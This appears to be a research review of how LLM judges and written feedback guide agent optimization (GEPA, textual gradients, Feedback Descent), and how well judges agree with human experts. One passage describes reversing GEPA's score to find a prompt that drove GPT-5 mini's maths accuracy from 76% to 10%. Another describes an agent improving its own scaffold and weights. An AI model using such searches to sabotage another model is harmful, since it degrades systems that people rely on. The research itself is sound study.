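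Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one gets the highest score, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts. The second judge was worse at scoring successful attempts above unsuccessful ones, with an AUROC 0.095 lower. It was also about three times worse at matching its scores to the actual chance of success. The experiment compared only two judges, so it cannot establish which of these weaknesses caused the collapse.

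A large gain in a judge's accuracy can also have only a small effect on the agent trained with it. The judge in *Dockerless* had an AUROC of 0.810 on attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 0.667 for an older judge. The agent trained with the *Dockerless* judge solved only 1.4 percentage points more of those problems than one trained with the older judge.

In creative writing, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the single-score judge but trained the better writer, at least according to the company's scoring model. On Jia and colleagues' test pairs, the pairwise judge picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time and the single-score judge 64.7%. Even at 57.5% accuracy, a judge gives the better draft an average advantage of 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15, which can add up over thousands of comparisons if the judge's mistakes are largely random. If the mistakes consistently favour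 one style, more training strengthens that style.

Zhang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, in September 2026. They trained two small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B) on either medical or scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, which gives eight settings. They tested each trained model on two sets of questions, which gives 16 comparisons for each change in the judging method. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers.

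Three models, rather than people, set the standard for accuracy. One of them was GPT-OSS-120B, so the standards for a good judgement and a good answer were not independent. If anything, this overlap should make accuracy a better predictor of the final scores.

| Change in judging method | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, smaller judge | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Better in 3 of 8 comparisons |
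| The same change, larger judge | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | Better in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict before explanation, compared with two other methods | Highest in 5 of 8 settings | Best in 12 of 16 comparisons |

In the last two rows, the more accurate method also tended to train the better model. But in the first two, marks helped training most with the judge whose accuracy they reduced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that marks are more useful because they distinguish between answers that would receive the same true-or-false verdict. Marks reduced ties in all eight settings, but they did not consistently benefit the models trained with the smaller judge, so fewer ties cannot be the whole explanation.

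In one medical setting, a judge that gave verdicts without explanations assigned identical rewards within 38.8% of groups early in training, compared with 6.2% when it wrote an explanation first. The trained models still scored almost the same on HealthBench (0.262 and 0.261), so the remaining groups seem to have provided enough signal for training.

The mismatch between accuracy and usefulness is also smaller than it appears in the first two rows. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as a complete error, while a mark that is one point off loses only a tenth of the credit. The effects on training were small too. With the larger judge, marks raised test scores by an average of about 0.01 out of a maximum of 1.

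None of these experiments directly tests whether the judge that agrees best with people trains the best model, but their results suggest a better way to choose a judge than overall accuracy on a mixed set of examples. Developers can have the model they intend to train make several attempts at each task, ask people to rank the attempts, and check whether the judge ranks them similarly. GRPO relies on the judge to distinguish between stories written by the same model from the same brief, which can be harder than telling a good story from a page of nonsense.

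## How can written feedback improve an agent's prompts and program?

Reinforcement learning has to turn every judgement into a number before it can adjust a model's weights, but a language model that edits an agent's prompts and code can use the written judgement directly. Written feedback can distinguish between very different faults that produce the same score. The two pull requests for the crash on empty files both scored 0.5, but one lacked a test and the other did not fix the crash. The comment "exporting an empty file still crashes the program" shows what to change much more clearly than the score does.

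Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) note in *Feedback Descent* that a preference between two pieces of work conveys at most one bit of information. One bit can at best halve a list of possible faults, so finding one fault among 1,000 takes at least ten comparisons, while a single sentence of written feedback can name it. That sentence may be wrong, so the main methods below still use a score or a preference to decide which edits to keep.

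### Language loss and language gradients

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed a procedure modeled on the training of a neural network. In ordinary training, the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation calculates the gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Zhou and colleagues treat each step of an agent as a layer and that step's prompt and tools as its weights, and they use language models to write the loss and the gradients in words.

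The agent first attempts a task while the program records the input, output, prompt and tool use of every step. A language model reads this record, τ, along with the task description, and writes the language loss:

L = LLM(P_loss(τ)),

where P_loss is a prompt template. The language loss consists of comments and a numerical score. The template can include the correct answer, but it does not have to.

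The criticism then passes from the last step to the first. For step n, with input Iₙ, output Oₙ, prompt Pₙ and tools Tₙ, a language model writes the language gradient

∇ₙ = LLM(P_grad(∇ₙ₊₁, Iₙ, Oₙ, Pₙ, Tₙ, L)).

The template includes ∇ₙ₊₁, the criticism of the next step, because a fault may become visible only after the step that caused it. Suppose an agent plans a story and then writes it, and the loss includes a complaint that nothing prepares the reader for the ending. The gradient for the writing step might be that the draft followed a plan with no clue to the ending. The gradient for the planning step could then be to add an early clue, even though the plan looked fine by itself.

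Three optimizers, each consisting of prompts for a language model, use these gradients to update the agent. One rewrites parts of the agent's prompts, another edits, deletes or creates tools, and the third adds, removes or moves whole steps. If an edit is invalid, the program retries it up to three times and then discards it. After each update, the program runs the same task again and restores the old agent if the language loss shows worse performance. The method can make this comparison without a coded metric because it still produces a numerical score.

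Zhou and colleagues tested the method on software development by asking for five small games, where 4 is the best possible mark:

| Game | GPT-4 with one prompt | Hand-built agent | Optimized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tank battle | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2048 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Snake | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Brick breaker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

On the four-paragraph writing task, optimization raised the GPT-4 agent's score from 6.0 to 7.4 and the GPT-3.5 agent's from 4.2 to 6.9. The optimizer found a sequence of planning, writing and revising that no person had designed.

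Every game improved, but five games with one score each are a very small test. GPT-4 graded the writing, and a language model's evaluation also guided the search, so part of the gain may come from preferences the two evaluators share. Competition mathematics gives firmer evidence because it has an answer key. The GPT-3.5 agent's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 38.8%, while a method that optimized each step's prompt separately, without passing criticism back, reached 22.5%. On short programming problems, the GPT-4 agent gained less than one point.

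The analogy with gradients is limited. A gradient gives a direction in which a small enough step will lower the loss, but an edit based on a language model's criticism may not improve the result, so the procedure has to be able to undo its edits. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that methods of this type often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave.

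### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with evolutionary search. It changes the prompts for an agent's steps without changing the model's weights. It keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts.

In each round, GEPA picks a candidate and one of its prompts, then runs the candidate on three training tasks. A feedback function returns a score and written feedback for each run. A language model uses the current prompt, run records, scores and feedback to identify which instructions led to success or failure, then writes a new prompt. GEPA runs the changed candidate on the same three tasks. If the score improves, GEPA adds the candidate to the pool and scores it on a larger set of validation tasks. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

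One agent in the experiments answered questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its original prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. GEPA's version explained that the first search often finds a page about only part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. It also gave an example in which the first page has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second search should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". A score could have shown that this prompt was better than the original, but not what advice to add.

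For questions that needed several searches, the feedback text in these experiments listed the relevant documents that the agent had yet to find. For instruction following, it listed the requirements that the answer had met and the ones it had missed. Ordinary code can produce such lists without a judge when it has the correct documents or a test for each requirement. GEPA's results are therefore better evidence for detailed feedback than for judgement.

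GEPA also uses its scores in an unusual way. Rather than always editing the candidate with the best average, it looks for candidates that are best at something. Suppose three candidates have these validation scores:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

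A leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A for editing three times as often as B and never picks C. B and C have the same average, but B's prompts contain something that works on task 4, and a later edit can build on it. GEPA drops any candidate that another one matches on every task and beats on at least one. A lucky run can make a poor candidate look best on one task, but this mostly wastes some edits, because GEPA makes the final choice by average score.

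This selection rule accounts for about half of GEPA's gain on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the researchers always edited the best candidate and 5.1 when they kept the top four. All three versions used written feedback, so the difference came from how they used the scores to choose candidates. In a separate comparison on six benchmarks, the researchers gave the same feedback functions to TextGrad, an earlier optimizer that also uses textual gradients. TextGrad raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 59.1, while GEPA raised it to 65.2.

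GEPA also did better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on most tasks. Across the six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2 before optimization, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them for validation, which uses only scores. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38.0 to 32.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because GRPO changed the model's weights and GEPA changed its prompts.

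The search and the final test used the same metric for each benchmark but different questions, so memorized answers would not have helped. The instruction-following test was stricter because it used kinds of requirements that were absent from the search, and Qwen3-8B gained less than two points on it.

A further experiment confirms that the score determines the direction of the edits. The researchers reversed the score so that GEPA looked for instructions that would make GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics without misstating the task. GEPA found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

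### From prompts to whole programs

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended GEPA's search from prompts to any text, including an agent's entire program. One experiment began with ten lines of code that made a single model call to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids. The optimizer expanded this into an agent of more than 300 lines that works out a rule, writes code to apply it, checks the code, and tries up to twice to repair it. If that fails, the agent asks the model for a direct answer. Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 32.5% to 89.5%.

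Another experiment optimized written advice for coding agents that work on Bleve, a search library. The feedback included the agent's actions, its errors and the test results. With the advice, Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate on unseen tasks rose from 79.3% to 98.3%, and the time needed fell by 47%. Tests both guided the optimization and determined the final scores, so the experiment does not show whether the advice also improved the style and design that maintainers care about.

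The optimizer also improved drawings and 3D models. A model that can read images rated separate aspects of each picture, and the rating for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle rose from 0.33 to 0.73. This rise is weak evidence by itself because the same kind of rating had guided the search. Five people also compared the optimized images with the original model's first attempts, and all preferred the optimized ones for all four subjects. Their preference is much better evidence that the search improved the images, although it does not separate the effect of written feedback from that of the ratings.

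### Feedback Descent

Feedback Descent needs neither a numerical score nor a pool of candidates. The optimizer keeps one best version, x*, and a language model proposes a new version, x. An evaluator compares the two:

E(x, x*) → (p, r).

Here p is 1 if the evaluator prefers the new version and 0 otherwise, and r is text that explains the choice and suggests improvements. If p = 1, the new version replaces x*. In either case, the program adds r to a history that the language model reads before its next proposal. Suppose the task is to draw a unicorn, and one attempt has a better horn but detached legs. The evaluator may reject the drawing, but its comments on the horn and the legs stay in the history.

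Lee and colleagues tested the method on drawings, prompts and molecules, with a different evaluator for each. GPT-5 mini compared the drawings in pairs, using criteria for a style such as stained glass or pixel art. It judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. After five rounds, the optimized drawings won at least 80% of the decided comparisons for all but one combination of subject and style, even against drawings by a model that knew the judge's criteria. The remaining combination had a 50% win rate. Because GPT-5 mini had also guided the search, the high win rates show that the method can produce drawings this judge prefers, but not that people would prefer them.

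For prompts, Feedback Descent used four of GEPA's benchmarks and reported accuracy on held-out questions. The benchmarks' metrics also guided the search, but on different questions. To obtain written reasons, the method looked for questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. A language model proposed descriptions of what those questions had in common, and a statistical test discarded any that did not match a consistent difference between the prompts. With Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 and GEPA 61.3. With GPT-4.1 mini, Feedback Descent averaged 66.6 and GEPA 67.0. A varied pool is therefore not essential, at least for an optimizer that can draw on a long history of reasons.

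The third task was to design molecules that might work as drugs. A program scored each molecule by combining an estimate of how strongly it would bind to a given protein with a measure of how drug-like it was. Over six proteins, the best molecules from Feedback Descent averaged 9.91, about the same as the best in a database of 260,155 molecules (9.89). TextGrad, which bases each proposal only on the latest molecule, averaged 7.89 after the same 1,000 steps. The same program guided the search and produced these scores, so the results depend on how well it predicts real binding.

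### MADE

Zhao and colleagues ran their evolutionary search with a system called MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), in which a judge marks the work against a checklist of requirements. The judge also describes what is wrong with the work, and the model that writes the next version receives this description. The experiments used four candidates and three rounds. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was the writer, and the stronger GPT-4o was the judge.

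On DevAI, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements and GPT-Pilot met 39.9%. The best of MADE's first four candidates met 48.5% before any evolution, so the three rounds of feedback and selection account for about 13 points of the 22-point lead.

However, the share of tasks with every requirement met fell from 3.6% before evolution to 1.8% afterwards. With 55 tasks, that is a drop from two to one, while GPT-Pilot completed three. A difference of one task is too small to show a real decline, but the search produced many more partial successes without producing more finished software. Its selection rule encourages this because a candidate's score is the average over its requirements, so meeting the final requirement adds no more than meeting any other.

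GPT-4o both guided the search and gave the final scores on two of the other benchmarks, including one for charts. Zhao and colleagues name no separate evaluator for DevAI, so GPT-4o may have done both there too. The DevAI result would be more convincing if people, or a judge not used in the search, had rechecked the requirements.

### How much does the text itself add?

Comparing whole methods cannot isolate the effect of written feedback, because the methods also search in different ways. Several projects have repeated the same search with and without the extra feedback. *Meta-Harness* (2026) tests an optimizer of scaffolds (often called harnesses) with scores alone, then with the addition of either summaries written by a language model or full records of the agent's runs.

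| Task and optimizer | Score or preference only | With more feedback | What the feedback added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, MADE | 54.3 | 59.9 | A judge's written suggestions |
| Molecules, Feedback Descent | 8.17 | 9.91 | Reasons and chemical data |
| Share of graphics-chip programs at least 10% faster than a standard version, optimize_anything | 12.9% | 32.3% | Compiler errors, failed tests, documentation and speeds |
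| Facility Support Analysis dataset, optimize_anything | 82.5 | 86.3 | A separate score for each aspect |
| Text classification (median), Meta-Harness | 34.6 | 34.9 | Written summaries |
| Text classification (median), Meta-Harness | 34.6 | 50.0 | Full records of the runs |

The experiment on molecules has the most informative controls. With preferences alone, the search did hardly better than generating many molecules without feedback, which reached 8.13. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the reasons among the molecules, the result fell to 7.81, so the content of the text clearly mattered. But the text also contained chemical measurements and comparisons with known active molecules, so removing it took away facts as well as criticism. The benefit also ranged widely, from 0.4 for one protein to 4.8 for another.

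In the chart experiment, a single attempt by GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.2. Searching with scores alone achieved more than half of the full system's gain over that baseline.

In the fourth row of the table, the extra feedback was a set of numbers, one for each aspect of the work, with no written criticism. With these numbers, the search reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 runs instead of about 600. The improvement came from knowing which aspect was weak, and a number can convey that as well as a sentence can if someone has defined the aspects in advance.

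A written summary can leave out details the optimizer needs. In *Meta-Harness*, summaries barely changed the median and lowered the best result from 41.3 to 38.7. *MoMHa* (2026), which also optimizes scaffolds for text classification, reports a best result of 41.0 with scores alone, 34.9 with summaries, and 57.0 with full records. Its explanation for the drop is that a summary can hide which of several model calls caused a failure. For example, "The agent misread the category" is of little use if five calls handled the category and only the third got it wrong.

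Combining written feedback with a correctness signal can help more than either alone. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet repeatedly attempted problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 60.0% with written feedback from a model, 70.0% when it learned whether its answer was correct, and 76.7% with both. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 70.0% and 76.7% is two problems. The study attributes 47.7% of all improvements to feedback, and the rest may have come simply from trying again.

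Written criticism can also help in training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trained a model to use a judge's criticism of its first answer, then replaced the criticism with a sentence that gave only "correct" or "incorrect". This generally made the results worse, except for first-answer accuracy on a set of logic puzzles under GRPO, where neither kind of feedback made much difference.

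In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model guided a biology search with few laboratory results to learn from, and repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation from the model. The difference in ranking accuracy was −0.011, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.007.

None of these comparisons involves fiction, where the quality of criticism is harder to check. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested it by adding faults to 1,300 stories and asking language models for feedback. The comments were specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed a story's biggest problem and misjudged when to criticize and when to praise. An optimizer that follows such comments might polish the dialogue of a story whose plot makes no sense, even if every comment is correct.

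### Benchmark scores or a goal in words?

Text can also take the place of the target. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, gave an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B up to 30 hours to improve its own scaffold and weights. In some runs, the agent received only a broad goal in words, such as more accurate use of knowledge on unfamiliar questions. In others, it received the name of a benchmark and could ask for its score. A separate program, which the agent could not edit, carried out the final evaluation. The table pairs each benchmark with the closest goal in words:

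| Test | Before | Goal in words | Named benchmark with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 12.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| AIME 2026 (30 mathematics problems) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| SimpleQA (500 factual questions) | 82.0% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

Benchmark scores led to better results on the first two tests and a much worse one on the third. The lead on Terminal-Bench is only three tasks. The lead on AIME is also doubtful, because the agents with goals about tool use and knowledge reached 70.0% and 66.7%, both higher than the agent that could ask for its AIME score.

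The difference on SimpleQA is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it comes from one run of each kind. The agent with access to the score finished 16 points below its starting score. The environment accepted any update that ran, whether or not the score rose, and had no automatic rollback like the one in Zhou and colleagues' method.

The researchers also had stronger models do the improving. With GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark scores again led to better results than a goal in words on AIME (70.0% against 56.7%) and Terminal-Bench (13.5% against 7.9%). With GPT-6 Astra, the goal in words did better on Terminal-Bench (9.0% against 6.7%), so neither kind of guidance was consistently better.

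This comparison differs from the one between scores and written criticism because nobody criticized the agent's work in words. An agent without a benchmark score had to write its own tests, which could change as the agent did. All the benchmarks have checkable answers. So do questions about facts, sums and commands, which is why an agent can write useful practice tests for them. An agent trying to write better stories would have to judge its own practice stories, and its judgement might have the same weaknesses as its writing.

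## How closely do LLM judges agree with human experts?

An LLM judge can replace an expert only if the two usually reach the same verdict. Researchers test this by giving the judge work that people have already assessed. The results vary with the kind of work, and the most common way of reporting them can make a useless judge look good.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It misleads when most items fall into one category. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 85 code changes that an agent had written at Meta. Hidden tests showed that 72 worked and 13 did not. The judge caught about half of the failures and approved 89% of the working changes, so its exact match with the tests was roughly 83%. A judge that approved every change would have scored higher,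 at 85%, but caught no failures.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an LLM judge matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105 responses by labelling every response faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the exact match, and pₑ is the exact match expected if the judge and the expert each gave every verdict as often as they did, but at random. For a judge that passes everything, pₒ and pₑ are equal, so kappa is 0. Shahidi and colleagues used Scott's π, a similar measure that calculates chance agreement from the judge's and the expert's combined verdicts. π was −0.08 for a judge that passes everything and 0.36 for the judge they tested.

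When judges give marks, researchers often report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's mark and the expert's. A judge that gives everything the same mark can have a smaller error than a lenient judge that ranks the work perfectly, as with the four stories scored for GRPO. Correlation measures how well the two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it makes sense to report both.

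### Why human disagreement sets a ceiling

Suppose one story in each pair is better, and each reader independently picks it 80% of the time. Two readers then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A perfect judge, which always picks the better story, would agree with any one reader on 80% of pairs. A judge can therefore agree with a reader more often than another reader does, but it cannot reach 100%.

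Comparing the judge with the majority of many readers raises this ceiling, unless the readers disagree because their tastes differ.

The ceiling may explain an odd pattern in the results of Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where people chose the answer they preferred, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows kappa for five of the judges:

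| Judge | Released | Human preferences (MT-Bench) | Correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The newer models are far better at recognizing a correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer a person will prefer. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so the newer ones may do better in normal use.

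Much of the gap between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench probably comes from LLM judges picking a winner where people saw a tie. The exact match reported by Norman and colleagues leaves out the pairs that people considered tied, while kappa includes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 85% but a kappa of 0.51, which they attribute to kappa's correction for chance. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and a chance rate of one third, that correction would only lower 85% to a kappa of 0.77.

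### Code

Shahidi and colleagues tested how well a judge running on Claude Opus 4.8 could tell whether changes worked. Hidden tests determined the correct answer, so differences of taste did not limit the judge. Although it could compare each change with one that a person had written for the same task, it missed half of the failures until the researchers improved its prompt. With the original prompt and no human-written change for comparison, the judge approved every change.

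Engineers did little better with the same limited information. Two teams reviewed 56 changes from the title, summary and code alone, spending about five minutes on each. Of the 36 that had failed the tests, one team did not identify 33 as incorrect and the other missed 32. Missing evidence limited accuracy here, and better judgement could not have supplied it. A judge that can run the code could obtain that evidence.

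Older tests of judges may also have been too easy. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) evaluated 26 models on 5,352 pairs covering code generation, code repair and test writing. On code generation, the judges it compared were all substantially less accurate than on earlier benchmarks. Judges can also miss faults that automatic checks catch. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge accepted four of the five solutions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure.

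Quality is harder to judge than correctness. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 judges could predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had chosen during real work. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The first column of figures below leaves out the pairs on which a judge's choice changed with the order, and the second counts them as wrong. The last column shows how often a majority of other people matched the developer's choice.

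| Kind of work | Best judge, stable verdicts only | Best judge, unstable verdicts counted as wrong | Majority of other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code as the developer types | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Editing code on request | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Answering programming questions in a chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so even the best judges were only a little better than chance at predicting what developers want. The human figures come from only 30 examples each, so the human ceiling is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. The judges were models from 2025 and earlier, the newest being GPT-5.

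Some of the disagreement was systematic. For code completions, LLM judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked as intended and too little to whether it was clear. Test suites and maintainers disagree in a similar way, but unlike test suites, the LLM judges could have considered readability and largely didn't.

Some code changes are abandoned for reasons that no judge could find in the code. Shahidi and colleagues also studied an agent at Meta that proposes changes to make software faster. On 43 recent changes, a judge tuned for an earlier version of the agent's workflow passed 12 of the 20 that Meta adopted and rejected 11 of the 23 that it abandoned. This agreement is close to chance (π = 0.07). But of the 57 changes whose review comments explained why they were abandoned, only 27 were abandoned for a problem visible in the code. The other reasons included duplicated work and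 an automatic clean-up of old proposals.

### Creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories posted on a Reddit forum, with both stories in a pair responding to the same prompt. The story with more votes counted as the better one. *LitBench* used only pairs in which the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so the winner had not had longer to collect votes.

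The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. A reward model (a model trained to score work) reached 78% after training on 43,827 other pairs. Asking a trained judge to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Reddit votes reflect the taste of a crowd and depend on things like who happens to be online. The more serious problem for optimization is that the results carried over poorly to AI-written stories. The reward model was used to pick the best and worst of many AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people then compared the pairs. They chose the story the model had rated higher 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. An optimizer usually has to choose between AI-written stories that are even closer in quality than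 these pairs.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, relied mostly on experts. They combined five sets of writing comparisons into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, four of the sets with expert verdicts. They also trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and the versions that professional writers had edited. The table compares the best of these with two general-purpose judges:

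| What the judges compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts (Synthetic Mirror) | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Long stories (Art or Artifice) | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and professionals' edits of them (LAMP) | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| An award-winning author and a student's imitation (Style Mimic) | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot answers rated by the public (LM Arena) | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
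| Average | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

The trained reward model's lead over o3 comes entirely from two test sets, Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. A commercial detector of AI text scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so a judge needed only to recognize which text was human. The reward model had trained on other examples from LAMP. On the other three sets, o3 averages 70.8% and the reward model 66.3%. Training on expert edits taught the model much more about the faults of AI prose than about how to tell two good human writers apart.

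A reward model that recognizes the faults of AI prose is still useful for improving an agent that writes it. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each of 100 AI-written texts, and the reward model agreed with their preferences 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the model's scores differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A gain of 0.2 points would therefore give an optimizer almost no evidence that a professional would prefer the edit.

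Shaib and colleagues applied the reward model to texts that their copy-editors had labelled as slop or not. Its scores correlated only weakly with the labels, at 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for answers to search queries, but the editors also hardly agreed with one another.

### Professional work

Patent applications combine technical writing, drawings and legal claims that define what the patent protects. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had a patent attorney mark 22 drafts from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and compared the marks with a judge's average over five runs:

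| Quality | Correlation | Mean error | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Resilience during examination | 0.04 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

On every quality except the claims, the mean error equals the difference between the judge's and the attorney's average scores, so on the other qualities the judge never scored a draft noticeably lower than the attorney did. The judge still ranked the figures well and the disclosure fairly well, and these two qualities account for much of the respectable overall correlation.

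The judge's marks for the claims were close to the attorney's but ranked the drafts no better than chance, probably because the drafts' claims differed little in strength. With only 22 drafts, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily be measured as 0.1. Only one attorney marked the drafts, so the comparison doesn't show how far experts agree about them.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An author of each original paper proposed the follow-up and stated the conditions it had to meet, which the researchers turned into rubrics for a judge running on GPT-6 Astra. The scientists then reviewed three of the resulting papers each, without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers split the reviews into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it:

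| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

(These percentages pool all the criticisms. When the researchers averaged over papers instead, the judge's agreement was 100%, 80% and 69%.)

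The whole procedure reproduced about 78% of the criticisms about major weaknesses but only 48% of those about quality and impact (the product of the last two columns). In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge gave the paper full credit on this point because it included comparisons with earlier work.

These figures measure only whether the judge noticed what the scientists disliked. A judge that found fault with everything would also do well, especially since none of the agents' papers met all the conditions. The perfect result on the first question is therefore less impressive than it looks.

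*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, compared LLM judges' marks with experts' marks for persuasive essays, biology answers and other work. The best method was to put one rubric in one prompt and ask for a mark, which lowered the mean error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with simpler or older judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, as did optimizing the prompt with DSPy. The best judge was about as accurate as a small group of non-experts and cost less than a thousandth as much. It is therefore a good substitute for non-experts, but the comparison does not show how much accuracy a developer loses by not hiring an expert.

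### Known biases

For an optimizer, consistent biases are more dangerous than random errors, and researchers have measured several in LLM judges.

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders should pick the answer shown first exactly half the time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. When the order was swapped, the typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 25% to 50% in earlier studies. The effect has shrunk, but newer models are not always less biased. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and the older GPT-4o by 4.5. On Mittal and colleagues' code edits, GPT-5 gave a stable verdict only about three quarters of the time.

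Judges' preference for longer answers seems to have shrunk the most. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and for every judge the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They used only one prompt, though, and the bias can still appear elsewhere. Mittal and colleagues found that in programming chats, judges favoured longer explanations while developers favoured shorter ones.

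LLM judges can agree with one another and still miss a serious fault in polished work. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a business plan for a Chinese tutoring company whose business was illegal under a 2021 policy. Claude, Gemini and GPT judges each gave the plan more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting. Agreement between judges fell by 21% to 34% when they first had to write down what they knew about the subject, which suggests that they had partly been agreeing about presentation. Developers therefore can't confirm a verdict just by asking a second model.

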